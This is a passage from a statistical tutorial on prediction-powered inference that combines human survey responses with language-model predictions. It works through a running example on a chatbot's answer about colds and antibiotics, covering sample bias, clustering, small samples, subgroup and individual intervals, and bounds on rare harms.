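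Invented profiles can easily break this condition. A researcher might ask a language model to make up 10,000 readers, or draw age, education and health separately from census tables, which creates combinations that few real people have. Suppose the 400 readers of the answer about colds are a random sample, but the invented readers have an average predicted risk 6 points above that of real readers. With λ = 0.547, the estimate is 3.3 points too high on average, and the 95% interval contains the true value only about 42% of the time, whereas the human responses alone would have given a valid interval.

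Comparing f̄_L with f̄_U would expose this mistake. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between the two has a standard error of 1.0 point, so a gap of 6 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is better to prevent the mistake by drawing the labelled sample at random from a list of real people.

The human sample itself is often unrepresentative. Researchers want to generalise to a broad population but recruit students or online volunteers, as Hullman and colleagues point out. In the earlier example, half of all readers have medical training, and 10% of the trained readers and 30% of the untrained come to hold the false belief, or 20% overall. If 80% of the volunteers are trained, the human mean is 14%. If the model predicts the same risk for everyone, the PPI++ estimate stays at 14%. The mean predictions also match exactly, so the check does not detect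 the bias.

The researcher can correct this by reweighting, giving each trained volunteer a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each untrained one 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which brings the mean back to 20%. If some types of people are more likely to abandon the survey, the researcher also divides each person's weight by the probability that someone of that type finishes.

Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, combine such weights with predictions. Their estimator is

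θ̂ = (1/N) Σ m(X_j) + (1/n) Σ w_i [Y_i − m(X_i)].

The first sum is over the target population's profiles, and the second is over everyone recruited, with a weight of zero for people who dropped out. The researcher fits the function m to the labelled data to predict human responses, using the simulated response as one of its inputs.

Like the doubly robust estimators described earlier, this estimator needs only either m or the weights to be right. Suppose m wrongly gives everyone a risk of 30%. With the correct weights, the estimate is 0.30 + 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.30) + 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.30) = 0.20. If m instead gives the correct risks of 10% and 30%, the errors average zero in both groups, so even equal weights give 0.20. With the wrong m and equal weights, the estimate is 0.14 again. The researcher has to estimate both m and the weights, and neither estimate will be exact. The interval is valid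 in large samples if the product of the two errors shrinks faster than 1/√N, so two moderately good estimates can be enough.

Guerdan and colleagues tested this on ratings of chatbot conversations. They created mismatches in the raters and conversations and made some raters drop out. One data set was entirely invented. Another used real conversations from the PRISM collection, but with GPT-5 in place of the human raters. The third, DICES, contained real people's ratings of how harmful a conversation was. The table shows the average coverage of 95% intervals.

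| Method | Invented data | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| PPI++ | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| Doubly robust, weights from two separate models | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

The usual way to get the weights is to estimate how common each kind of case is in the two populations, estimate the probability of completion, and divide one by the other. With text, both estimates are noisy and their ratio is even noisier. Guerdan and colleagues got better results by training a single model to produce the ratio. Coverage improved, but on DICES these intervals were three times as wide as those of PPI++. The mismatches were deliberate, so the near-zero coverage of PPI++ isn't an estimate of how often ordinary studies fail.

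Weighting can't correct the interval if people with the same profile respond differently in the two populations. Suppose 20% of readers form the false belief, and 60% of them finish the survey, compared with 90% of the others. Then 14% of the finishers hold the belief. If the same thing happens among readers of every age and education, weighting by those traits won't correct the estimate. Song and colleagues created a similar problem in house-price data by making expensive houses up to ten times as likely to enter the labelled sample. Every method they tried gave biased estimates, including using the labelled data alone. The problem has to be addressed during data collection, for example by following up people who didn't finish.

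### Tuning the model on the labelled sample

The rectifier is meant to measure the model's error for new people. If a researcher fine-tunes the model on the 400 readers' answers, its errors will be smaller for those readers than for anyone else. In the extreme case, the tuned model reproduces all 400 answers, so its mean prediction for them matches their actual mean of 12% and the rectifier is zero. If it still predicts 21% for the other 10,000 people, PPI with λ = 1 gives 0.21 − 0 = 0.21. This estimate has the model's full bias, and its interval is narrow because the model appears to make no errors.

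Song and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 labelled cases from the housing data, then reused 1,000 of them for the correction. For three of the four regression coefficients, the 90% intervals covered the true value only 47 to 54% of the time, and they were about a third as wide as the intervals from the labelled data alone. When they trained the model only on cases not used for the correction, the PPI++ intervals covered the true value 88 to 95% of the time.

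Choosing a prompt on the labelled sample usually does less harm, because a choice among a few prompts can't fit the sample's noise as closely. Suppose a researcher tries 20 prompts, all with a true correlation of 0.35, and keeps the one with the highest correlation in the labelled sample. If the prompts' chance errors are independent, luck raises the chosen prompt's measured correlation to about 0.43 with 400 readers and about 0.62 with 30. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval then contains the true value 94% of the time with 400 readers but only 88% with 30.

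The simplest repair is to tune on some people and correct with others, which wastes responses. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, use every response for both purposes without letting a model predict an answer that it was trained on. With 400 readers, their method, cross-prediction, works as follows:

1. Divide the readers at random into ten groups of 40.
2. Train ten models, each on the 360 readers outside one group.
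3. Let each model predict the 40 responses that it was not trained on, and average the errors over all 400 readers.
4. Let all ten models predict the responses of the unlabelled sample, and average those predictions.
5. Subtract the average error from the average prediction.

A model is trained on neither the 40 readers left out nor the 10,000 unlabelled people, so its average error cancels as in ordinary PPI. Zrnic and Candès tested this method, cross-prediction, on satellite images of the Amazon, where they had as few as 319 reliable measurements of deforestation. It gave narrower intervals than either PPI with a split sample or the measurements alone.

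"Training" can include choosing a prompt, as long as the researcher repeats the whole choice within each set of 360. But the interval is valid only if the ten models make similar predictions, which is hard to verify for a complex model. If two prompts are almost tied, the researcher may end up choosing different prompts for different sets, and the predictions may differ a lot. The method can also require a lot of computation. In their simulations, Zrnic and Candès trained 30 more models to estimate the standard error, which is easy with small statistical models but not with a large language model. The original form of cross-prediction also has no λ to limit the influence of weak predictions, and in some of Song and colleagues' tests it gave wider intervals than the labelled data alone.

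Wei and Zhu use a variant that takes less computation, in which a single model trained on all the responses makes the predictions for the unlabelled sample. That model has slightly more training data than the models used to estimate the prediction errors, so the bias cancels only approximately. They also try training on earlier waves of the same survey, which leaves all the current responses for the correction. If opinions have changed since then, the predictions get worse, which makes the interval less precise but doesn't reduce its coverage.

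For researchers who fine-tune the model, *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) derives a rule for dividing the human responses between training and correction. It also proposes training the model to reduce the variance of its errors. Ordinary training also penalises a constant error, which the rectifier would remove anyway.

A model's pretraining data may include a published study of the same question. This makes it risky to replace people with simulated responses, but Hullman and colleagues note that PPI requires only that the model has not trained on the study's own samples. If a model repeats a published average, it does so for both the labelled and unlabelled samples, and the error cancels. The interval can be wrong when a researcher reanalyses data that are already online and the model has memorised the labelled people's answers but not those of the unlabelled people.

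A researcher can rule this out by recording the predictions before anyone has answered. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, simulated people who had taken part in a local survey in 2025 and preregistered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 questions that were new in 2026. They were testing whether simulation can help choose survey questions, but the same procedure would protect a PPI study and would also stop researchers from adjusting the prompt after seeing the results.

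### Responses that are not independent

The usual standard error is calculated as if all the responses were independent. Suppose the 400 responses come from only 100 readers, who each read four of the chatbot's answers. A reader who is misled by one answer is more likely to be misled by another. If two responses from the same reader have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the human mean is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times what the usual formula gives, and a 95% interval contains the true value only 78% of the time.

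Statisticians call such groups of related responses clusters. A cluster can also be a household, a school class or a village, as in the Ghanaian vaccination trial. If a reader responds to two answers and the model simulates that reader's responses to the other two, the reader belongs to both samples, so the samples are not independent of each other either.

In October 2026, Broska and Howes published a correction called Cluster-Robust PPI++. It first adds up the deviations within each cluster g:

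ε_g = Σ (Y − θ̂) over the labelled responses,

Z_g = Σ (f − f̄) over the labelled responses − (n/N) Σ (f − f̄) over the unlabelled ones,

where f̄ is the mean of all the predictions. The estimated variance is then

Var(θ̂) ≈ (1/n²) Σ (ε_g − λZ_g)²,

with one term for each cluster. The method also chooses λ from the cluster totals, as Σ ε_g Z_g / Σ Z_g².

The correction adds up the deviations within each cluster, then squares the sum. If four responses from one reader each deviate by 1 in the same direction, squaring the deviations separately gives a total of 4, but adding them first gives 4² = 16. If two deviate upwards and two downwards, the sum is 0. The variance therefore grows when responses within a cluster deviate in the same direction, and the researcher doesn't need to know how strongly they are related.

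Broska and Howes tested the method on 67,062 frames from 2,266 Japanese television news broadcasts. They estimated the share of frames that showed the prime minister, which was 10.9%. A face-recognition system supplied the predictions, and people had labelled every frame, so the researchers could hide most of the labels and compare each interval with the true share. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and ordinary PPI++ intervals, which ignore this, contained the true share only 25 to 54% of the time. With the correction for this similarity, coverage was 93 to 95% in every setting but one.

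The exception had labels for about 3,400 frames from only about 113 broadcasts. Coverage was 88%, and using the labels alone raised it only to 90%. The number of clusters can therefore matter more than the number of responses. When the researchers could label only 5% of the frames, labelling whole broadcasts gave almost twice the error of spreading the labels across all broadcasts. For the same reason, a developer who can afford 400 responses should prefer one answer from each of 400 readers to four from each of 100, unless recruiting readers is the main expense.

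The method handles only one kind of cluster at a time. If a developer wants to generalise from four answers to everything the chatbot writes about colds, the answers are also a sample, and a very small one. The researcher also can't use the predictions to choose whom to interview, for example by favouring people whose responses are hard for the model to predict.

### Too few human responses

With few human responses, weak predictions can make PPI++ less precise than the human mean. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch*, derived the threshold given earlier, a correlation of 1/√(n − 2), from an exact formula for the variance. For normally distributed data and a very large unlabelled sample, the variance of PPI++ relative to that of the human mean is

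1 + [1 − (m − 2)ρ²] / (m − 1).

Here m is n if the researcher estimates λ from the whole labelled sample. With cross-fitting, the researcher estimates λ on each half of the sample and uses it for the other half, so m is n/2. The 1 inside the brackets is the loss from estimating λ, and (m − 2)ρ² is the gain from the predictions. The minimum correlation is therefore higher with cross-fitting, at 1/√(n/2 − 2).

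The last two columns of the table show what happens to the variance at a correlation of 0.2.

| Human responses | Minimum correlation, whole sample | Minimum correlation, cross-fitting | Change in variance, whole sample | Change in variance, cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 | +1.5% | +7.6% |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 | −1.9% | +0.3% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 | −2.9% | −1.9% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.07 | −3.7% | −3.5% |

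The losses are small, but the gains from simulated participants are also small. The median correlation in the 12 experiments with digital twins was 0.028. At that correlation, a researcher estimating a mean would need about 1,280 human responses before PPI++ gave any improvement.

Estimating λ from the whole sample also makes the interval too narrow. The usual formula estimates the variance as

(1/n) [ s_Y² − s_fY² / Var(f) ],

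where s_Y² is the sample variance of the human responses and s_fY is their sample covariance with the predictions. The second term can't be negative, so the PPI++ interval comes out narrower than the one from the human responses alone even if the predictions are random numbers. A narrower interval is therefore no evidence that the predictions helped. Mani and colleagues tested this on protein data with predictions that had a correlation of 0.81. With 20 labels, the coverage of PPI++ was only 87%, lower than that of the labels alone.

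Cross-fitting fixed the coverage in their tests, but it requires a higher correlation, as the table shows. Taking λ from a pilot avoids this requirement if the pilot's participants are not in the labelled sample, because λ is then fixed in advance. A poorly chosen λ can still make the estimate less precise, but it no longer makes the standard error misleading. The interval also relies on a normal approximation, which needs a reasonable number of people with each outcome. This is a problem when almost nobody is harmed.

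### When the survey answer misses the harm

PPI corrects the predictions to agree with people's answers, so if those answers are systematically wrong, the estimate will be wrong by the same amount. Suppose only 60% of readers who believe that antibiotics cure colds admit it in the survey, because the rest are embarrassed. The PPI++ estimate in the running example was 12.5%, with an interval from 9.6% to 15.5%, but the true share would be 0.125/0.6 = 21%. A larger human sample would only narrow the interval around 12.5%. The simulated responses alone gave 21%, so the correction would have replaced a correct figure with a wrong one, and nobody could have detected this from the data.

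Careless answers can cause an error in the other direction. If 10% of the participants choose yes or no at random, half of that 10% appear to hold the false belief. An estimate of 12.5% would then correspond to a true share of (0.125 − 0.05)/0.9 = 8.3%. Random answers to a yes-or-no question pull the estimate towards 50%, whereas random fluctuations around a person's true opinion on a rating scale would average out and only widen the interval. Attention checks remove some careless participants, but they also change who is in the sample. In DICES, they led to the exclusion of 19 of the 123 raters.

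A survey may also measure the wrong thing accurately. Hullman and colleagues give "helpfulness" as an example of a concept so open to interpretation that simulating people's answers about it has limited value. We can't learn from a question asked straight after reading whether the false belief lasts, or whether the reader later demands antibiotics from a doctor. A single question about antibiotics would also miss a reader who answers it correctly but concludes that a high fever needs no attention.

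The best fix is to measure the outcome that matters, even if only some participants can provide it. In the earlier design, 5,000 people read the answer and the developer interviews a random 500 of them a week later. If all 5,000 also fill in a short survey right after reading, their survey answers can serve as the predictions, and will probably predict the interview results much better than simulated responses do. The remaining errors come from the interviews themselves.

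### After the study

An interval describes particular readers and a particular text at the time of the study. If the chatbot's readership later changes, the developer can use the doubly robust estimator to reweight the old responses to match the new readers. This works only if the study included people of every relevant type, since reweighting can't represent teenagers if none took part. People with the same profile must also still respond as they did before, and a public campaign about antibiotics could quickly change their responses.

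Simulating the new readers doesn't solve this problem. If their predicted risk averages 25%, subtracting the old rectifier of 8 points gives 17%, but the model may not overestimate by 8 points for these readers. The developer could check with 100 new human responses. In the running example, the difference between the old and new rectifiers would then have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the check would reliably detect only changes of about 10 points or more. If the developer rewrites the answer, the estimand changes and the developer has to repeat the study with people.

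The model that makes the predictions can also change during a study. If the provider updates it between the predictions for the labelled sample and the rest, the two sets effectively come from different models and the bias may no longer cancel. Making all the predictions with one fixed version prevents this.

### A checklist

Song and colleagues consider it largely impossible to test whether the samples are comparable and whether the predictions are independent of the samples. They advise researchers to rely on study design and knowledge of how the data were produced, and to report the result from the human responses alone next to the PPI estimate. The table shows which conditions a researcher can ensure in advance and which still need an argument.

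| Assumption | What the design can secure | What the researcher must argue |
|---|---|---|
| Same population | Draw the labelled sample at random from a list of real people, and follow up those who don't respond | The list represents the intended readers, and non-responders resemble responders with the same profile |
| Independent predictions | Fix the model, version and prompt, and store all predictions before anyone answers, or use cross-prediction | For data that already exist, the model has not memorised the labelled people's answers |
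| Independent responses | Recruit many clusters and calculate the standard error from cluster totals | Different clusters don't influence each other |
| Enough human responses | Set a minimum sample size from a pilot, and take λ from the pilot or from cross-fitting | The normal approximation is good enough for this outcome |
| Valid human measure | Test the question, follow participants up, and use a better measure for a random subset | The answers reflect the belief or behaviour that matters |
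| Still applicable | Record the date and the exact text, and collect new human responses after a major change | People with the same profile still respond as they did in the study |

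## Does the guarantee say anything about a particular reader?

If the study of the answer about colds meets every condition on the checklist, the PPI++ interval puts the share of readers who end up with the false belief between 9.6% and 15.5%. A woman about to read the answer might want to know how it will affect her, but as Song and colleagues explain, PPI estimates population quantities such as means, regression coefficients and treatment effects.

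| What the statement describes | Example | What PPI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Population mean | 12.5% of readers end up with the false belief | Estimate it |
| Subgroup mean | 20% of readers over 70 end up with it | Estimate it, given enough labelled people over 70 |
| Population quantile | On a scale from 0 to 100, 90% of readers rate their belief in antibiotics at 60 or lower | Estimate it |
| One person | This woman will end up with the false belief | Give no guarantee |

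### Groups of readers

To estimate the share among readers over 70, the developer applies PPI++ to the people over 70 in both samples. If a tenth of readers are over 70, the 400 labelled readers include only about 40 in that group. With the same share and correlation as before, the margin of error grows from 3.0 points to about 9.5. Bringing it back to 3.0 would require 400 labelled readers over 70, and doing the same for ten groups of that size would require 4,000 labelled readers.

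The predictions may also help less within a group than overall. Suppose a model predicts 10% for every reader with medical training and 30% for every reader without it, and those are the true rates. Across all readers, the predictions have a 0.25 correlation with the responses and could raise the effective sample size by 7%. Within each group, every reader has the same prediction, so the gain is zero.

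Groups shrink quickly when researchers combine characteristics. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compared two clinical prediction models across 156 groups of patients. Of the groups defined by one characteristic, 75% were large enough for an adequately powered test, compared with 31% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three.

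A developer who searches the data for the worst-affected group will tend to overestimate that group's share. Suppose the 400 readers are divided into 20 groups of 20, and the true share is 12% in every group. By chance alone, the worst-looking group will show a share of about 27% on average. *Chiseling* (2025), which proposes a method for finding the people who benefit from a treatment, describes the difficulty as using the same data both to identify a group and to draw conclusions about it. The simplest remedies are to name the groups before the study, or to search for them in one half of the sample and estimate their shares in the other half.

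Even if the developer names 20 groups in advance, each group's interval can still miss the true value. If the intervals are independent and each has 95% coverage, the probability that at least one misses is 64%. To keep that probability below 5%, the developer can use 99.75% intervals, which are about 54% wider.

Shrinkage makes estimates for small groups steadier by pulling each one towards the overall average. It lowers the average error across groups, but Emmenegger and colleagues warn that it may invalidate the interval for any single group. It is therefore poorly suited to finding out whether one group fares much worse than the rest.

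### Quantiles

PPI can estimate a high quantile the same way it estimates the median, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the interval has the stated coverage. If the 90th percentile of the ratings is 60, a tenth of readers give ratings above 60, but the quantile doesn't identify which readers they are.

Comparing quantiles can't show how individual readers' ratings change either. Suppose half the readers would give a rating of 20 after the original answer and 60 after the rewritten one, and the other half would do the reverse. Every quantile would be the same for both versions, even though each reader's rating would differ by 40 points between them.

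### How an average gain can hide harm

The same problem arises with yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose 80% of people hold a correct belief about antibiotics without reading the chatbot's answer, and 85% hold it after reading. The average gain is 5 percentage points, but each participant is in only one condition, so the study can't show how many people went from right to wrong because of the answer. All three populations below fit the results.

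| Type of reader | Population A | Population B | Population C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with or without the answer | 80% | 70% | 65% |
| Right only with the answer (helped) | 5% | 15% | 20% |
| Right only without the answer (harmed) | 0% | 10% | 15% |
| Wrong with or without the answer | 15% | 5% | 0% |

Let p₀ be the share who are right without the answer, p₁ the share who are right with it, and d the share harmed. Everyone harmed is wrong after reading, so d can't exceed 1 − p₁, which is 15%. Everyone harmed would have been right without the answer, so d can't exceed p₀ either. If the answer had lowered the share of correct beliefs, at least that many people would have been harmed, so d is at least p₀ − p₁. Together,

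max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ d ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁).

In the example, d lies between 0 and 15%. More participants, human or simulated, would give more precise estimates of the 80% and the 85%, but the range for d would stay the same.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, shows how to narrow the range with covariates. Write μ₀(X) and μ₁(X) for the shares who are right without and with the answer among people with characteristics X. The bounds hold within each group, so they can be averaged over the groups:

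E[max(0, μ₀(X) − μ₁(X))] ≤ d ≤ E[min(μ₀(X), 1 − μ₁(X))].

Suppose the developer asks everyone beforehand whether they have ever taken antibiotics for a cold.

| Group | Share of readers | Right without the answer | Right with it | Bounds on the share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never took antibiotics for a cold | 80% | 95% | 90% | 5% to 10% |
| Took them | 20% | 20% | 65% | 0% to 20% |
| Everyone | 100% | 80% | 85% | 4% to 12% |

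One extra question has shown that the answer harms at least 4% of readers. Most readers belong to a group that does slightly worse, and the overall gain comes entirely from the smaller group. The 4% is based on the larger group's average effect, and PPI can estimate average effects in named groups. With 2,000 people in each condition, even human responses alone would give an interval of about 3.2 to 6.8 points for the larger group's loss, which would show harm to at least 2.5% of all readers.

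Kallus applied these bounds to a French experiment on job counselling. Moving unemployed people from a private counselling service to a public one would have slightly raised the share who found work within six months. Without covariates, the data were compatible with no harm to anyone. Adding covariates, though they were not very informative, raised the lower bound and its confidence limit above zero, so some people must have been worse off.

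Kallus also proves that the share of people harmed can be narrowed to a single value only if, for practically every set of characteristics, at least one of the two outcomes is certain. It is generally impossible to tell who was harmed. Groups with a negative average effect are a sensible place to start looking, but they may include people who benefited.

### Could digital twins count the harmed readers?

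A digital twin can predict both outcomes, so a developer could count the twins that switch from right to wrong. Suppose the twins match the human figures of 80% and 85%, and 3% of them switch. Another set of twins could match both figures equally well with 15% switching. No human data could show which set is right, because each person supplies only one of the two outcomes. PPI can correct each percentage but not how often the two outcomes occur together, so the 3% depends entirely on the model.

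There are reasons not to trust the simulated answers. According to *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), Park and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated people, built from interviews, can predict individual answers well and still misrepresent how attitudes vary together across a sample. In the Swedish vaccination trial, Batistoni and colleagues found that paying people raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. Four models fine-tuned on related studies estimated the effect at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. Models fine-tuned on the trial's pilot estimated 1.6 to 2.8 points, close to the pilot's estimate of 1.6.

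Those pilot-trained models also best predicted who would be vaccinated. But most of the variation between people has nothing to do with the treatment. Batistoni and colleagues calculate that an effect of 5 points changes the Brier score, a standard measure of the error in predicted probabilities, by only about 0.002. A twin could therefore predict individual outcomes well and still be badly wrong about whom a text harms.

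A method by Ji, Lei and Spector (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects*, offers a way to use twins without trusting them. Let R(0) be 1 if a reader would be right without the answer and 0 if not, let R(1) be the same with the answer, and let H be 1 if the answer harms the reader. For every reader,

H ≥ 0 and H ≥ R(0) − R(1),

H ≤ R(0) and H ≤ 1 − R(1).

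For each profile, the twin's predictions determine which of the two lower limits and which of the two upper limits to use. R(0) and R(1) enter each limit separately, so the researcher can estimate its average from people randomly assigned to the two conditions. Any choice gives valid bounds. In the example about past use of antibiotics, the best choices give bounds of 4% and 12%. If poor predictions led the developer to use 0 and 1 − R(1) for everyone, the bounds would go back to 0 and 15%.

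Bad twins can therefore make the bounds wider but not wrong, as long as the predictions don't use the reader's own response. Ji and colleagues' general method also handles outcomes such as ratings, and it narrowed the bounds in all three of their applications to real data. Twins that predict individuals weakly would probably narrow the bounds only a little.

### Intervals for one person's answer

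Predicting how one reader will respond is easier than finding out how a text changed that reader, because the response can be observed. The model's prediction alone isn't reliable enough for this, so it needs an estimate of how wrong it might be. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), simulated respondents' average answers were about 0.4 standard deviations from the human averages, but individual answer patterns overlapped with the matched person's only around 40% of the time.

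Conformal prediction puts an interval around each prediction that contains the actual response with a chosen probability. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a simple version called split conformal prediction. With 400 readers who rated their belief in antibiotics from 0 to 100, and a model that has not trained on their ratings, a 90% interval takes three steps:

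1. For each reader, calculate the distance between the predicted and the actual rating.
2. Sort the 400 distances and take the 361st smallest, because 0.9 × 401 = 360.9. Suppose it is 35 points.
3. For a new reader, add 35 to the prediction and subtract 35 from it. A predicted rating of 40 gives an interval from 5 to 75.

If the new reader comes from the same population, the new distance is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking. The probability that it is among the first 361 is 361/401, or just over 90%. This holds even if the predictions are poor, though the interval is then wider. Unlike a PPI interval, this one wouldn't shrink towards zero with more participants, because it reflects how much individual readers differ from what was predicted for them.

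The 90% is an average over readers. If the interval always contains the response for nine tenths of readers and never for the other tenth, its coverage is still 90%. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none under the age of 25. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) reports a comparison in which the ordinary method had an overall coverage of 90 to 91% but missed the 90% target in subgroups by 27 to 34 points.

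For a yes-or-no outcome, average coverage can be almost meaningless. If the answer leaves 8% of readers with the false belief, predicting "no false belief" for everyone gives 92% coverage but is wrong about every reader who ends up with the belief.

### Why coverage can't hold for every profile

Barber and colleagues explain why no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every profile without assumptions about how people respond. Suppose profiles are so detailed that no two readers share one, as with digital twins. The sample then contains nobody with the new reader's profile. Imagine a second population in which readers with that profile all give a rating of 100, while everyone else responds as before. The data look the same in both populations, so the method produces the same intervals. To be valid in the second population, the interval for that profile must include 100 at least 90% of the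 time.

The same argument applies to every other rating. On a scale from 0 to 100, the interval must therefore be at least 90 points wide on average, which makes it useless. For outcomes without a fixed scale, its expected width is infinite.

Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, 90% coverage in every group making up at least a tenth of the population. A 99% interval meets it, because a group of that size with more than 10% misses would by itself cause more than 1% misses overall. Their main theorem shows that no method can meet the requirement with intervals essentially narrower than these, which are very wide. For groups as small as 1% of readers, the developer would need 99.9% intervals, and with fewer than 999 labelled people these cover the whole scale.

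The requirement can be met if the researcher lists the groups in advance. If the groups don't overlap, the developer can apply the three steps to each one separately. Each group then needs at least nine labelled people for a 90% interval, and many more for a stable one.

Readers can belong to several groups at once, such as people over 70 and people with medical training. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, developed a method for overlapping groups. For a target of 90%, its coverage in a group G lies between

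0.9 and 0.9 + (number of groups) / [(n + 1) P(G)],

where P(G) is the group's share of the population. With 20 groups and 4,000 labelled people, coverage in a group that makes up a tenth of readers is between 90% and 95%. With 400 labelled people, the upper limit exceeds 100%, so nothing in the formula prevents the intervals from being far too wide. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that the method's prediction sets were much larger than optimal in practice.

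### The risk for people with one profile

The reader might settle for knowing the probability that someone with her profile ends up with the false belief. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) shows that, without assumptions, estimating this probability is no easier than predicting whether she will be misled. If nobody shares a profile, the data look the same whether everyone has a 12% risk or 12% of people are certain to be misled and the rest are certain not to be. An interval for her risk that is valid in both cases must usually include 0% or 100%.

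Barber's formula gives the minimum width. If every reader really had a 12% risk, a 95% interval for one reader's risk would have to be at least

1 − 0.05 / (2 × 0.12) = 0.79,

or 79 percentage points wide on average, however many people took part. The PPI++ interval for the population share was 6 points wide with only 400. Barber's result is especially discouraging because it requires only that the intervals be right on average over readers, not for each one. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites similar results for the mean or median response at one profile.

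Researchers can do much better by assuming that people with similar profiles respond similarly. *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (Sui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends PPI to the average response among people with a single profile. The method gives more weight to labelled people who more closely resemble the target profile, and uses the weighted prediction errors to correct the predictions. In tests on census incomes and the popularity of blog posts, its intervals were substantially narrower than those from similarly weighted labelled data alone.

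The number of similar people in the sample limits how precise an estimate for a particular reader can be. A profile with only age and education matches many people but describes the reader poorly. Using a twin's profile with hundreds of answers would describe her better but leave hardly anyone in the sample who resembles her. Even a precise estimate would be an average over people like her, only some of whom end up with the false belief.

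### The worst-affected reader

A guarantee for the worst-affected reader would have to hold for every profile at once. Suppose the answer does no serious harm in one population, and a second population is identical except that one reader in a million takes the answer as a reason to ignore a dangerous fever. A study of 10,000 people has a 99% chance of including no such reader, so it would nearly always give the same result in both populations. Any method that correctly rules out serious harm in the first population would therefore nearly always wrongly rule it out in the second. A larger study would have the same problem, because the harmed readers could be rarer still.

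Simulating a million readers doesn't solve this problem either. The model might flag an unusual profile as vulnerable, and that would be a good reason to recruit people who fit it. But if the model flags nobody, the labelled sample can't show whether it overlooked someone, because the rectifier measures errors only for the kinds of people who took part. A finite study can therefore bound the worst case only with an added assumption, such as a limit on how differently two people with similar profiles can respond. The participants' responses can't prove that this assumption holds for everyone else.

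A study can bound the average effect on a worst-affected share of readers, if the developer chooses the size of that share. For yes-or-no outcomes, Kallus derives this effect from the average effect on all readers and the share harmed. In the example where the answer harms 4% to 12% of readers, between 40% and 100% of the worst-affected tenth go from right to wrong, as does everyone in the worst-affected hundredth.

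## Can it show that a harm is rare?

The false belief about antibiotics affects about 12% of readers. Suppose the developer also worries about a rarer, more serious harm, in which a reader with a dangerous infection puts off seeing a doctor because the answer about colds was reassuring. If this happened to 1 reader in 10,000, an answer with a million readers would harm 100 of them. The developer wants evidence that the rate is lower than that.

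### What people alone can show

Suppose n randomly chosen readers see the answer and none of them comes to harm. If the true rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the highest rate at which the result would still occur in 5% of studies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* derives the exact version for small trials of new treatments. Drug-safety specialists call the approximation the rule of three. With 400 readers, the bound is 0.75%. A bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 readers, or $150,000 at $5 each. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies within subgroups. If a tenth of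 the 30,000 readers are over 70, the bound for that group is only 1 in 1,000.

This is the best case. If one participant is harmed, the bound rises to 4.7/n, and the developer would need about 47,000 people. Even a fairly safe text can easily harm one person in a study this large. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, half the limit, only 22% of studies with 30,000 people would find no harm.

Some people would have put off seeing a doctor even without reading the answer, so a count of delays doesn't show how many the answer caused. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a safety study of a painkiller, faced the same problem with liver problems. If none had occurred among its 1,250 patients, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 2.4 per 1,000. But about 16 were expected even without the drug, so the study added a control group of similar size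 and another of 10,000 patients from a different period. Comparisons of this kind need far more people. If 1 in 1,000 people would delay without the answer and the answer adds 1 in 10,000, the earlier sample-size formula for experiments gives about 1.6 million people per group.

### PPI++ when nobody comes to harm

If no labelled reader comes to harm, every human response is 0, so the sample variance and the covariance with the predictions are also 0. This makes λ 0, and the PPI++ estimate is 0 with an interval from 0 to 0. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, this happens in 67% of studies with 400 people. A larger sample only partly solves the problem. With 3,000 people and three expected cases, the ordinary 95% interval for human responses contains the true rate only about 80% of the time.

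Fixing λ at 1 avoids the collapse but adds noise. Suppose the model flags 1% of readers as likely to come to harm, and none of 30,000 participants does. Even with unlimited profiles, chance variation in the number of flagged participants gives the estimate a one-sided margin of error of about 9 in 10,000. The human responses alone would give an upper bound of 1 in 10,000.

### Intervals that are valid in any sample size

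For human responses alone, the exact binomial calculation above is enough. Combining human responses with predictions requires an interval that does not rely on the normal approximation. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe one in an appendix to the original PPI paper. The researcher splits the permitted 5% error between two intervals, one for the average prediction and one for the rectifier, and then combines the intervals. The only extra assumption is that the outcomes and predictions lie in a known range.

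One way to get such intervals is from a concentration inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard example, gives a margin of

√( ln 20 / (2n) )

for outcomes between 0 and 1. With 30,000 people this is 0.71%, or 71 times the bound from the rule of three. The inequality uses only the range, so it allows for outcomes as variable as coin tosses. A bound of 1 in 10,000 would take 150 million people. For PPI the margin doubles, since a prediction error can be anywhere from −1 to 1.

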